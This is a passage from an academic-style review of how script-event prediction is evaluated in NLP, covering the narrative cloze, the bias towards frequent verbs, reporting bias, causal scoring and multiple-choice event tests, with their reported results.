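Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to predict script events from domain-specific text*, tried the same methods on Schank and Abelson's example of eating in a restaurant. They collected 143 stories from the website Dinners from Hell, where people describe terrible restaurant meals. Student annotators marked every verb as related or unrelated to the restaurant script, and only 30.7% of the 8,202 verbs were clearly related. The researchers hid only events with related verbs, which left 2,273 items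 that were much closer to a script than those from ordinary news.

Which method did best depended on the measure. The best program overall, a version of bigram probability, had an average rank of 272, compared with 298 for a list that ranked events by how often they occurred in training. Its MRR was also better, at 0.089 against 0.062. But its recall at 50 was 0.43, below the frequency list's 0.50, which no method beat. The results are weak evidence about scripts in general because there were so few stories, all about restaurants where something went wrong.

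One mistake in this study shows a problem with how events are represented. The program had to choose the three most strongly connected events in a story about a birthday dinner, where the family had so many pizzas that they barely had room to eat. It chose deciding on a restaurant, having pizza and having room. The program could not tell "had pizza" from "had room" because it recorded both as (have, subject).

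### Events with several participants

Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, proposed a richer definition of an event. Their example is "Mary emailed Jim and he responded to her immediately." In the original notation, Mary's chain is (email, subject), (respond, object), and Jim's is (email, object), (respond, subject). From these a program can learn that people who get emails respond and that people who send them get responses. It cannot learn that the response goes to the person who sent the email. Pichotta and Mooney wrote each event as a verb with three slots, for the subject, the object and the object of a preposition:

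email(Mary, Jim, –), respond(Jim, Mary, –)

This creates a counting problem, because another document will have a Susan and a Tom. Pichotta and Mooney replaced the names with variables and recorded only which participants two events share. If Mary asks Bob a question and Bob answers, the program records that the object of "ask" is the subject of "answer". It treats anyone who appears in only one of the two events as "other". They could then add up the counts from every document with the same pattern. To rank candidates, they used 2-skip counting and the bigram probability of Jans and colleagues.

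The new events made the test harder because a program now had to supply the verb and fill every slot, and one wrong participant made the whole answer wrong. Pichotta and Mooney made this somewhat easier by telling the program which participants the hidden event involved. They trained on about 1.1 million New York Times articles and tested on 10,000 hidden events, first as full events and then as the older pairs of a verb and one role.

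| Program | Recall at 10, full events | Recall at 10, verb and one role |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 0.216 | 0.297 |
| Method of Jans and colleagues | 0.209 | 0.282 |
| Multi-argument events | 0.245 | 0.336 |

Every program did worse on full events. But learning from full events helped even on the easier task, where a program that did so and then dropped the extra participants from its guesses beat the older method. Pichotta and Mooney also introduced a baseline that ranks events by frequency alone, ignoring the story and giving the same list for every item. It did slightly better than the method of Jans and colleagues on both tasks.

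They avoided nouns altogether, and Pichotta and Mooney (2016) explain why in *Statistical Script Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks*. With 10,000 verbs, 10,000 nouns and 50 prepositions, there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible events, so almost none would occur often enough to count. Their later program was a neural network that produced an event one part at a time. The counting program treated "the plane flew" and "the plane flew over land" as unrelated, but the network used the same representation of "flew" for both.

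The network's recall at 25 was 0.152, compared with 0.124 for a counting program like their earlier one. Human raters gave the network's guesses an average score of 3.67 out of 5 and the counting program's 2.21. The gap is proportionally much wider in the ratings, as one would expect if many of the network's answers marked wrong were good guesses that didn't match the article.

### The cloze as a language modelling task

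Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, then treated the task as a language modeling problem. Recovering a missing item from a sequence is very close to what language models are trained to do. If each event is treated as a word and each chain as a sentence, a standard language model can predict the missing event without any special theory of scripts.

They chose a log-bilinear model, a type that Mnih and Hinton had introduced for words in 2007. It gives each event two vectors, one for when the event is part of the context (c) and one for when it is a candidate (t), plus a single number called a bias (b). To predict the next event from the previous N, it first combines their context vectors:

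v = m₁ ⊙ c₁ + … + m_N ⊙ c_N

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching components, and m₁ to m_N are weights for each position, so that a recent event can count for more than an earlier one. The model then scores each candidate f and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(f | context) = exp(t_f · v + b_f) / (sum of the same expression over all candidates)

For a toy example, let "arrested" have the context vector (1, 0) with position weights (0.5, 0.5), and "charged" the vector (0, 1) with weights (1, 1). Then v = (0.5, 1). If "convicted" has the candidate vector (2, 2) and a bias of −1, its score is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If "said" has the vector (0, 0) and a bias of 1.5, its score is 1.5 in every context. With only these two candidates, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. A high bias raises a common event's score in every context, but another event can still score higher if its vector fits the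 context well. Training adjusts the vectors, weights and biases to make the events that actually came next more probable.

To fill a gap, the program inserted each event from its vocabulary in turn, computed the probability of the whole chain, and ranked the events by that probability. Events after the gap therefore affected the ranking too.

Rudinger and colleagues trained on 16.7 million chains from the New York Times. Their vocabulary was the 12,452 events that occurred at least ten times, and their test had 17,836 items from 5,000 later chains. They included chains with as few as two events, so in almost a third of the items the program had just one known event to work from.

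| Program | Average rank | MRR | Recall at 10 | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 400 | 0.186 | 29.5% | 48.0% |
| PMI | 1115 | 0.057 | 11.6% | 28.6% |
| Ordered PMI | 1382 | 0.083 | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Bigram probability | 868 | 0.181 | 29.8% | 48.3% |
| Log-bilinear, two events of context | 294 | 0.221 | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| Log-bilinear, four events of context | 292 | 0.223 | 36.6% | 56.8% |

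The log-bilinear model performed best on every measure and at every chain length. The comparison favoured PMI and bigram probability, because the researchers tuned them separately for each measure but tuned the log-bilinear model only once, for perplexity.

The frequency list nearly matched bigram probability on recall and did much better on average rank. Its top 50 events, which were the same for every chain and made up 0.4% of the vocabulary, included 48% of the hidden events. Jans and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their results do not show how much of their 0.518 recall came from using the chain.

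More context also helped only a little. Rudinger and colleagues point out that the frequency list did better on longer chains, which suggests that longer chains contain more common events. The log-bilinear model's lead over the list in recall at 50 was about 9 points on chains of two events and about 10 on chains of ten or more. Increasing the context from two events to four added half a point overall, and using six brought no significant gain. If the model had learned whole scripts, seeing more of the story should have given it a bigger advantage. These figures suggest that it mostly learned which events are common and which tend to follow one another closely.

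### Better learners or a poor test?

Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models of this kind are better at learning scripts than the earlier methods, or the narrative cloze is not a suitable test of script knowledge. They left the question to future research.

The model with the best score may not have been the best at learning scripts. PMI did worst on most measures, yet many of the events it associated with eating were sensible, such as tasting, smelling, cooking and being served. Chambers later attributed PMI's low scores mainly to the number of very common events among the answers.

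Another experiment weakened the case for specialised event programs but did not settle the question. In *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference*, Pichotta and Mooney (2016) trained one neural network on events from Wikipedia and another on plain sentences. Each had to predict the first event of the next sentence, including all its participants. For the sentence network, they parsed its generated sentences and extracted the events. The event network was exactly right 2.3% of the time and the sentence network 2.0%. When they gave partial credit for each correct component, the sentence network was slightly ahead. A program trained only on sentences can therefore do about as well on this version of the test as one trained on events.

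Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*. They trained a language model, a PMI program and a new program on several thousand novels. The new program estimated how much introducing one event into a story would raise the probability of another. On the cloze, the language model had a recall at 100 of 65.3%, compared with 5.6% for the new program and 1.8% for PMI.

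They then gave each program an event, such as "X fell", and had it produce the event most likely to have come before. Their program returned "X tripped", the language model "X came" and PMI "X featured". Human judges rated how likely the original event was to follow from each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The new program averaged 49.7, the language model 36.0 and PMI 34.9. When the task was to continue a chain of three events, the language model came closer to the new program, scoring 57.4 against 60.1, while PMI scored 44.3.

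The ratings are an imperfect check on the cloze, because the researchers barred all three programs from suggesting the 20 most common events, which probably hurt the language model most. But the language model's lead on the cloze also depended on common events. When the researchers dropped every item whose answer was among the 500 most common events, its recall at 100 fell from 65.3% to 0.25%, while the other two programs improved. The second 2015 conclusion, that this form of the cloze is a poor test of script knowledge, fits these results much better than the first.

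## Frequent verbs and the dispute over what the ranking measures

In 2017 Chambers, who had devised the test with Jurafsky, rejected both conclusions Rudinger and colleagues had offered. He argued that researchers had altered the test over the previous five years without realising it, and that the altered version mostly measured how well a program predicts common verbs. He thought the test could still be useful if researchers went back to its original purpose.

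### Four changes to the test

Chambers traces the changes to the 2012 experiments of Jans and colleagues, whose set-up later researchers adopted. The biggest change was that software wrote the test items. In 2008, annotators had read each article and listed the protagonist's events by hand. Jans and colleagues used whatever chains the parser and the coreference program produced, errors included. If the software takes "he" to be a senator when it is the senator's lawyer, the answer key will include an event the senator took no part in. A program trained on the same software's output may have learned the same errors, and then scores points for them. Chambers complains that such a test shows how well models match "our flawed text pre-processing tools".

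The new items also give the gap's position in the text, which the original test left out. This helps language models because they rely on text order. The software also follows everyone in an article, even people mentioned only twice, whereas the annotators had followed one main character per article.

The remaining change is that the software lists a repeated event every time it occurs, while the 2008 annotators listed it once. Chambers prints one of the resulting chains, in which every verb has the same person as its subject: criticized, said, distributed, asking, said, said, said, said, admitted, asked. Hiding each event in turn gives ten items, and the answer to five of them is "said". A program that ignores the chain and always guesses "said" is therefore right on 5 of 10, or 50%. Under the original rule, "said" counts once, leaving six items, and the same program is right on 1 of 6,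 or 17%.

Chambers found that variants of "said" make up 20% of the automatically extracted data, so any list of fifty guesses that includes them has a recall of at least about 0.20. In 2016, *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* had already criticized researchers for raising their scores on the test without showing that their programs had learned more about narratives.

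The changes let researchers run thousands of items without paying an annotator, and Chambers concedes that human involvement is expensive. But he objects to what the score measures, and a larger sample makes the score more precise without changing that.

### Why PMI did so badly

Published results on the cloze contradicted one another. Ranking events by frequency worked best in some papers but not in others, and PMI did poorly in some and came close to the best in others. Chambers suspected that common events explained the disagreement. He trained several programs on Associated Press stories and tested them on 1,000 chains chosen at random from stories not used in training. The table gives recall at 50, first for predicting a verb and one role, then for predicting the verb with all its participants.

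| Program | Verb and one role | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 0.338 | 0.322 |
| PMI | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| PMI with rare events cut off | 0.391 | 0.364 |
| Bigram probability | 0.465 | 0.408 |

The cutoff removes from PMI's list of guesses every event that occurred fewer than a set number of times in training. This raised PMI's recall about tenfold, from far below that of the frequency list to above it. Earlier researchers had blamed PMI itself for its low scores, but Chambers concluded that the cause was the number of frequent events among the answers.

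His explanation is probably only partly right, because PMI overrates rare events whatever the test contains. Belyy and Van Durme (2020) give some evidence of this in *Script Induction as Association Rule Mining*. Even after they removed the ten most common events, mostly reporting verbs such as "say" and "think", and took only the longest chain from each article, PMI had a recall at 50 of just 0.03. Recall rose to 0.28 when they ignored pairs of events that had occurred together fewer than 100 times.

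On their final test set, however, PMI with this correction scored 0.29, while bigram probability and the frequency list both scored 0.32. These gaps are much smaller than those Chambers found, which supports his wider point that the ranking of methods depends on settings that papers do not always report.

### What kind of event each program guesses

Chambers also measured how common the guesses were, using their information content:

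information content of e = −log P(e)

P(e) is event e's share of all events in the corpus, so a rare event has a high information content. The average information content of the guesses was 5.8 for the frequency list, 6.7 for bigram probability and 9.4 for PMI. Chambers does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, a typical guess from the frequency list makes up about 1 in 56 events, and a typical PMI guess about 1 in 680. With natural logarithms, the figures are about 1 in 330 and 1 in 12,000. A typical PMI guess is therefore at least twelve times rarer than one from the frequency list. The average for bigram probability is much closer to the frequency list's than to PMI's.

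In one of Chambers's test items, the known events are that somebody scored, set up, headed and challenged, presumably in a football match. The frequency list begins with "said", "have" and "had", and the bigram probability list begins with "made", "said", "scored" and "accused". PMI's first five guesses are "scored", "beat", "played", "missed" and "hit", all of which would suit a sports report. Chambers's table does not show the hidden event, so the reader cannot tell which method ranked it highest. If it was "said", frequency and bigram probability did better than PMI, although their guesses are less specific to football.

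A guess with low information content can still be right, and a program that guesses "said" in newspaper text often is. The figures describe the guesses, not the answers. They do show that two programs can have similar recall for very different reasons, which recall alone does not distinguish.

### What writers leave out

The tenth event on Chambers's frequency list is "killed", with the protagonist as the victim. It is common in Associated Press stories because reporters write about deaths and seldom cover routine events such as eating breakfast.

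Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006.

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
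| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that people murder almost four times as often as they breathe. Gordon and Van Durme explain the mismatch with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because owning the book follows from paying for it. People also write about what interests them, whether or not it is typical.

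This supports Modi's observation that writers leave out what is obvious to the reader. In the birthday pizza story from Dinners from Hell, the writer mentions the bill only because the manager halved it. An automatic test built from such stories will seldom hide an ordinary payment, and a program trained on them will have few examples of one to learn from.

Gordon and Van Durme add that people do report expected events if they care about them, and that reporting bias differs between genres. Newspapers report the charge, the trial and the sentence in a criminal case even when each follows predictably from the last. This may be why the convincing examples of learned chains so often involve arrests and convictions. The sequence of events in a restaurant meal is much harder to learn from the news.

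### Dropping the test or choosing events by hand

Rudinger and colleagues did not say outright that researchers should abandon the cloze. They noted that it had become the standard evaluation, whether or not Chambers and Jurafsky had meant it as a rigorous one. Dropping it would end the misleading comparisons but leave researchers without a way to compare programs until somebody built a replacement.

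Chambers wanted to keep the test but have a human annotator choose the items again. The annotator would include only core events, those that matter to the situation, and leave out reporting verbs and parser errors. He thought well of InScript, a collection of about 1,000 stories that crowd workers wrote about ten set situations, with events and participants marked by annotators. But he said someone might still have to decide which of its events were core. *Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions* (2017) soon applied the same idea to multiple-choice items.

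The 2015 restaurant experiment had already tried something close to Chambers's proposal, with mixed results. Three annotators marked each verb as related to the restaurant script, unrelated or uncertain. All three agreed on 70.3% of the verbs. At least two agreed on 99.4%, but this was nearly inevitable with three people who rarely chose "uncertain". People can evidently pick out core events, though they disagree about a fair number of them. Even on these events, no program beat the frequency list on recall at 50. Core events are common within a single situation, so selecting them by hand removes "said" from the answers but keeps the advantage of guessing common events.

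Reporting bias also limits the proposal, because an annotator working from a newspaper can reject a bad event but cannot add one that the reporter left out. InScript partly avoids this problem because its writers had to describe a given situation.

### Cause and co-occurrence

Weber and colleagues instead faulted the statistics that programs use to connect events. PMI and language models both rely on which events appear together, and events can appear together for reasons that have nothing to do with a script. In their main example, people eat popcorn and cry at sad films, so the two events occur in the same stories even though eating popcorn doesn't cause crying. The film is a confounder, a common cause that makes two other events look related. They take a similar example from earlier work, in which hurricanes lead to both evacuations and donations, so the two become associated.

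Invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 stories and that 100 of them involve a sad film.

| | Sad film | No sad film | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Somebody eats popcorn | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Somebody cries | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Both | 20 | 9 | 29 |

People cry in 13% of all stories but in 21% of the popcorn stories (29 of 140), so a program that counts co-occurrence will connect eating popcorn with crying. Within each column, however, popcorn makes no difference. People cry in 40% of the stories with a sad film and 10% of those without one, whether or not they eat popcorn.

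Weber and colleagues therefore ask a different question. Imagine a reader partway through a story, and suppose that someone secretly replaces the next passage with one in which the first event happens. If this makes the reader expect the second event more, the first event is causally relevant to it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability after such an intervention is P(e₂ | do(e₁)). Under their assumptions about how texts arise, one can calculate it by averaging over the contexts c in which the first event might have happened:

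P(e₂ | do(e₁)) = sum over c of P(c) × P(e₂ | e₁, c)

The ordinary conditional probability has the same form but uses P(c | e₁) in place of P(c), which gives extra weight to the contexts in which the first event usually occurs. Conditioning on popcorn therefore also makes a sad film more likely. In the example, inserting popcorn into a story gives a 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% chance of crying, the same as the overall rate. Inserting a sad film raises the chance of crying from 10% to 40%.

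This calculation needs the context, but because of reporting bias the text may not mention the film. Weber and colleagues had crowd workers read 2,000 passages and rate how likely it was that each of six candidate events had happened without the passage mentioning it. The researchers first trained a neural network on the novels alone to predict the next event from the preceding text and events. They then trained it further on the 2,000 passages with the unstated events included, and averaged its predictions over those passages.

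To get the final score for how well event l follows event k, they also divide the probability of l after an intervention on k by the sum of l's probabilities after every possible intervention. An event that is likely to follow anything, such as "said", therefore gets a low score. PMI has much the same effect because it divides by how common an event is. Some of the new program's preference for specific events must come from this division, and it is hard to say how much the causal adjustment adds.

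### The cloze without common answers

To find out how far each program relied on common events, Weber and colleagues built seven versions of the cloze with 2,000 items each. The first was the ordinary test, and the others left out items whose answer was among the 50, 100, 125, 150, 200 or 500 most common events. The table shows recall at 100, in per cent.

| Most common answers left out | Causal program | Language model | PMI |
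|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 65.3 | 1.80 |
| Top 50 | 7.10 | 28.1 | 3.30 |
| Top 100 | 7.00 | 9.70 | 3.36 |
| Top 125 | 7.49 | 6.30 | 4.10 |
| Top 150 | 7.20 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Top 200 | 8.20 | 1.70 | 4.90 |
| Top 500 | 9.10 | 0.25 | 7.00 |

The language model loses more than half its recall when the 50 most common answers are removed, and the causal program overtakes it somewhere between 100 and 125 removed answers. By the last row, the language model finds 5 of the 2,000 hidden events. Weber and colleagues conclude that it had almost no ability to predict informative events such as "drink" and "pay", both of which were still among the answers after they removed the top 200.

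That conclusion is too strong. They describe removing items from the test, but not removing the same events from the programs' guesses. The language model could still fill its hundred guesses with common events that could no longer be right. If it ranked "drink" 101st, behind a hundred excluded verbs, it would score nothing, even though "drink" was its first choice among the remaining events. The model loses its lead at about the point where the number of excluded events matches the length of the guess list, as one would expect if this was happening. This version therefore favours programs that avoid common events, reversing the ordinary cloze's bias towards programs that guess them. A fairer version would also bar the excluded events from the guesses.

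The causal program also scored low, missing more than nine in ten hidden events in every version. The table is therefore better evidence against the language model's 65.3% than for the causal program.

The human ratings are firmer evidence because they do not depend on what a novelist happened to write. When the programs had to name an event that would explain a given one, the causal program had a statistically significant lead. The language model gave "came" or "sat" in 57% of its answers. When the programs had to continue a chain of three events, the causal program and the language model did not differ significantly.

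Weber, Belyy and colleagues (2021), in *Human Schema Curation via Causal Association Rule Mining*, combined the causal score with the kind of human judgment that Chambers had asked for. Their program generated candidate sequences of events from New York Times articles, and one of the researchers chose 150 from the best thousand. Annotators then named each situation and filled in its participants, which took about half an hour per sequence. To check the results, the researchers inserted an event from one sequence into another and asked people to find the intruder. This tests whether the events belong together, regardless of which ones a journalist would have mentioned.

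### Does fitting the text count as knowledge?

A defender of the cloze can argue that predicting text well is evidence of knowledge about events. A program cannot predict that a conviction follows a charge without having learned something about courts, and "said" is a sensible prediction for newspaper text. Pichotta and Mooney describe the automated test modestly, as a measure of how well systems predict "events as they co-occur in text". If the test measures only that, a high score is not misleading.

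Abandoning the test does not answer this defence. Chambers's experiment partly answers it by showing how much recall a program can get with no knowledge of the chain. But bigram probability beat the frequency list by 0.127 in the same experiment, and that gain must come from the known events. He also did not run the log-bilinear model, which had given Rudinger and colleagues their result. His proposal to use core events chosen by people would be a better answer than his numbers because it would test the defence. If a model fits text well because it understands events, it should still do well when "said" is never the answer.

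The popcorn example answers the defence in principle, because a program with perfect knowledge of co-occurrence would predict crying after popcorn, which fits the text but is wrong about the script. In practice, knowledge of scripts is harder to separate from prediction of text. The causal program was itself a neural network trained to predict events in novels, and the human annotations covered only 2,000 passages, so much of its knowledge must have come from fitting text. Weber and colleagues mainly changed how its predictions were used, and human judges preferred the result. A model can therefore contain more knowledge of events than is apparent when it ranks candidates by probability.

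Reporting bias complicates the defence further, because a model that fits text closely also learns what writers choose to mention. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared estimates from language models of the time with published statistics on how often people do things. The models gave better estimates than text counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but overestimated rare events such as dying even more than text counts did. When prompted for the result of a man turning on a tap, one model produced water running in a steady stream and another produced a fire breaking out.

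Larger models corrected some of this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM named objects' typical colours much better than smaller models did, and came closer to human judgments. Colours are simpler than events, though. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests reporting bias as one reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, since unlikely events are overrepresented in text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. Someone who knows how restaurants work would seldom confuse the two, but a program that confuses them can still have high recall on events taken from the news.

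## Choosing the next event from a list of candidates

Chambers wanted people to choose which events to hide, but a system would still have had to search thousands of candidates for the answer. *What Happens Next?* (Granroth-Wilding and Clark, 2016) had already replaced this search with a multiple-choice question. Its test, the multiple-choice narrative cloze (MCNC), gives a system a series of events involving one protagonist and asks it to choose the next event from five candidates. One candidate is the event that the article mentions next, and the other four come from elsewhere in the corpus.

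### Why they gave up ranking

Granroth-Wilding and Clark, two Cambridge researchers, were interested in programs that write stories. Such a program needs a way to judge how plausible a continuation is, given the story so far, and a verb with one role doesn't give enough information for that. In the original notation, performing surgery and performing a play are both (perform, subject), and going to church is the same event as going on holiday. Granroth-Wilding and Clark therefore recorded the verb's other participants too. Pichotta and Mooney had done this in 2014, but they left out the nouns, which Granroth-Wilding and Clark kept.

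Ranking becomes impractical when events include their nouns. Putting money in a clubhouse cash machine and putting a robber in jail are then separate entries, so the list of possible events grows too long to rank, and a hidden event's position in it means little. When the system chooses from only five candidates, the tester can describe each event in as much detail as they like. The score is the percentage of items the system gets right.

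### The Giardino item

The items come from New York Times articles in the Gigaword Corpus. Granroth-Wilding and Clark extracted the event chains automatically, much as Chambers and Jurafsky had, but also counted some states as events, so that "Giardino was upset" becomes part of Giardino's chain. They removed the ten most frequent combinations of verb and role from the test chains. One combination, (have, subject), made up 3.5% of the training data.

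To make an item, the program takes the events before a certain point as the context and the event that follows as the answer. It then draws four other events at random from the corpus. In each of these, it replaces the original protagonist with the current one, and any other people or things it has tracked with ones from the current article. Without this step, the right answer would often be the only candidate with a familiar name. Finally, the program shuffles the five candidates.

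The example follows someone called Giardino, who died, attended a reunion, specialized as a partner, described the chairman as a product, held a position, was appointed to the board, led an effort, improved an operation, proposed a cut and played a role. The candidates for the next event are as follows.

| Candidate | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| received a response | possible in almost any article |
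| drove a mile | out of place in an account of a career |
| seemed | impossible to judge, because the software lost the rest of the phrase |
| discovered the truth | possible, though it sounds more like a crime story |
| modernized a procedure | close to improving an operation and proposing a cut |

Most readers would choose the last one. The "next" event in this test is the next one in the text, and it may have happened earlier. This chain, for example, begins with Giardino's death and then turns to Giardino's career, as obituaries do. Granroth-Wilding and Clark acknowledge that their method ignores time, and warn that a program might predict "live" after "die" simply because the two often occur together.

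People can at least attempt this question, unlike the McCann item. Granroth-Wilding and Clark considered that an advantage, but they tested it only informally. Those trials suggested that extraction errors and badly chosen distractors were a problem, though not common enough to invalidate the results. They planned a large human study, but the paper reports no human score, so an accuracy of 50% or 60% can be compared only with guessing.

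### The compositional model

Their best program was a neural network that compares events two at a time. For each event, it starts with 300 numbers for the verb and its role, and 300 for each of up to three participants. The researchers had learned these numbers beforehand with word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words found in similar surroundings. They treated each event chain as a sentence. Two layers reduce the 1,200 numbers to a single vector of 300 for the event. Further layers take the vectors of two events and produce a coherence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the two are to come from the same chain.

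For training, the researchers paired each event with another event from its own chain and with a random event from outside it. The network's loss is −log(coh) for a true pair and −log(1 − coh) for a false one. A coherence score of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 if the events belong together and 2.30 if they do not, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total. To answer an item, the program averages a candidate's coherence with every event in the context:

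score(c) = [coh(c, e₁) + … + coh(c, eₙ)] / n

| Method | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 20.0% |
| Word vectors from general news text | verb | 24.6% |
| Word vectors from general news text | verb and participants | 29.0% |
| Bigram probability | verb and role | 29.7% |
| PMI | verb and role | 30.5% |
| Vectors learned from event chains | verb and role | 40.2% |
| Vectors learned from event chains | verb, role and participants | 42.2% |
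| Compositional network | verb, role and participants | 49.6% |

PMI and bigram probability do equally well at choosing from a list, although bigram probability did far better in the ranking tests. One would expect this if much of its lead came from common verbs. The distractors come from the same corpus as the answers, so a common event is about as likely to be a wrong candidate as the right one, and a program that always chose the most common candidate would do little better than guessing.

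Learning vectors from event chains gave the largest improvement, probably because vectors, unlike PMI, let a program use what it has learned about similar events. Granroth-Wilding and Clark attribute the compositional network's further gain of 7.3 points partly to its ability to treat a verb and its object as a unit, so that "play golf" and "play dead" can have very different vectors. The network also had the advantage of being trained to distinguish events in a chain from random events outside it, which is almost exactly what the test requires. The word2vec vectors were not trained this way, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

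### What the wrong answers give away

Drawing distractors at random makes some items too easy and others impossible. In an article about business, for example, a program can reject "drove a mile" by topic alone, without knowing how careers unfold. It can therefore score well above chance without learning which events tend to follow which.

Replacing the participants can also make wrong answers easy to spot. *EVEVAL* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a set of event tests for language models, includes an item about what seems to be a fishing dispute. Canada agrees, pays, imposes a fee, sends a boat, responds and lifts the fee, among other things. The candidates are that Canada votes player, seems, advises, is ok, or conducts the review. A system can reject at least "votes player" on grammar alone, without looking at the context. The correct answer is the review, but a government that has just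 lifted a fee might equally well advise somebody, so the item has two defensible answers.

The score also depends on which distractors the program draws. *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives* turned the original 69 documents into 349 multiple-choice questions and averaged the results of ten runs, each with new distractors. Its PMI scores, computed from 287,000 paragraphs of news, novels and blogs that a classifier had identified as narrative, gave 48.8% accuracy. PMI trained on 1.5 million chains from ordinary news scored 30.9%, and the best neural network scored 46.7%. The 18-point improvement over ordinary PMI suggests that the choice of training text can matter as much as the choice of model. The lead over the neural network is weak evidence, because it is smaller than the sampling error on 349 questions, which is about 2.7 points. The compositional network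 scored only 43.3% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on a different set.

### Checking the items by hand

*Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions* tested the effect of cleaning up the items. The researchers, who included Chambers, generated a multiple-choice test automatically and then edited it by hand. They removed very common events and obvious extraction errors. They kept a hidden event only if it shared a participant with the context and a person judged it plausible there. They also replaced the distractors' participants with similar ones from the context, so that the substitutions would look less odd. Each item had five distractors instead of four, so random guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time.

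They compared several ways of building an event's vector from the vectors of its words. Their own models multiply the numbers in the verb's vector with those in its participants' vectors, so a single noun can change the meaning of the whole event, as when "throwing a football" becomes "throwing a bomb".

| Model | Automatic items | Hand-checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Role factor tensor (verb multiplied with each participant separately) | 46.5% | 72.1% |
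| Neural network similar to Granroth-Wilding and Clark's | 45.3% | 68.5% |
| Elementwise multiplication | 45.4% | 67.7% |
| Predicate tensor (verb and all participants multiplied together) | 41.1% | 66.1% |

Every model scored more than 20 points higher on the clean items, and the researchers took the difference as support for Chambers's complaint about automatic tests. But the best and worst models are the same on both sets of items, and the two in the middle are nearly tied on each. The noisy test therefore ranked the models about as well as the clean one, but it was a much worse measure of their ability, since a model that scored 46.5% on it chose correctly on 72.1% of sensible items.

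The higher figure is also biased, because the person checking the items judged whether the true event was plausible. This removes surprising events along with nonsensical ones, and real stories contain both. The procedure also did not require the distractors to be implausible, so some items may still have had two good answers.

### Recognising the rest of the sequence

Picking out a single event can also be too easy. In *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) found that scores were around 98% in their set-up, so they reversed the task, giving the system one event and asking it to recognise the rest of the sequence.

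Each item has six sequences of six events, all starting with the same event. One is a genuine sequence from a New York Times article. In each of the others, the first event is followed by five consecutive events from a different article. The model computes the probability of each whole sequence and chooses the most probable one. Random guessing is correct 16.7% of the time.

On 2,000 items, a standard neural language model scored 26.3%. Two related models, which compress the whole sequence into five codes and then reconstruct it from them, scored 33.9% and 34.0%. The codes are meant to keep a script consistent, because language models depend heavily on recent context and can follow "he denied charges" with "he pleads guilty".

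The false sequences are hard for a model that uses only neighbouring events, because everything after the opening event is a real stretch of another story, and such a model can detect a problem only at the first join. The low scores may also arise because some runs of events are probable whatever comes before them, since they consist of common events, and a model that compares raw probabilities will tend to choose those. The test therefore measures a mixture of how well a model judges long-range coherence and how well it avoids a bias towards common verbs.

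### From event graphs to pretrained models

Most later work on MCNC uses a smaller set that Li, Ding and Liu released in 2018, with 140,331 training items and 10,000 test items. The New York Times text behind the original set is not freely available, and extracting the events requires complicated software. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative Approach for Script Event Prediction via Contrastive Fine-tuning*, note that the smaller set includes only chains with extracted relations between their events. They collected results on this set, and Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) added more in *EventGround*.

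| System | Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Event-Comp | Granroth-Wilding and Clark's compositional network | 49.57% |
| PairLSTM | also uses the order of the context events | 50.83% |
| SGNN | adjusts each event's vector using a graph of events that occur together | 52.45% |
| RoBERTa-base with event graph | pretrained language model plus outside knowledge about events | 58.66% |
| BART-base | pretrained language model with a classifier | 60.00% |
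| GraphBERT | pretrained language model combined with an event graph | 60.72% |
| Zhu and colleagues, BART-base | compares the probabilities of the candidates | 62.94% |
| Zhu and colleagues, BART-large | the same, with a larger model | 64.82% |
| DeBERTa-large | a newer pretrained model | 65.67% |
| EventGround with DeBERTa-large | the same model plus an event graph | 66.05% |

The 49.57% for Event-Comp exactly matches the 2016 figure, which suggests that later researchers copied it instead of running the program on the new items. The rest of the table is a more reliable record of progress. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large amount of general text, brought the biggest improvement. Event graphs helped less as the models improved. Cheng and colleagues' graph, which links events by relations such as cause and contrast, added 0.83 points to a small RoBERTa model but only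 0.38 to DeBERTa-large. The large pretrained models had probably already learned most of what the graph contained.

Zhu and colleagues trained BART, a model that reconstructs damaged text, in two stages. They first hid one to three events in each training chain and had the model write the missing ones. They then had it compute a probability for each of the five candidates and trained it to raise the right candidate's share of the total. They call this second stage contrastive fine-tuning because the model learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers.

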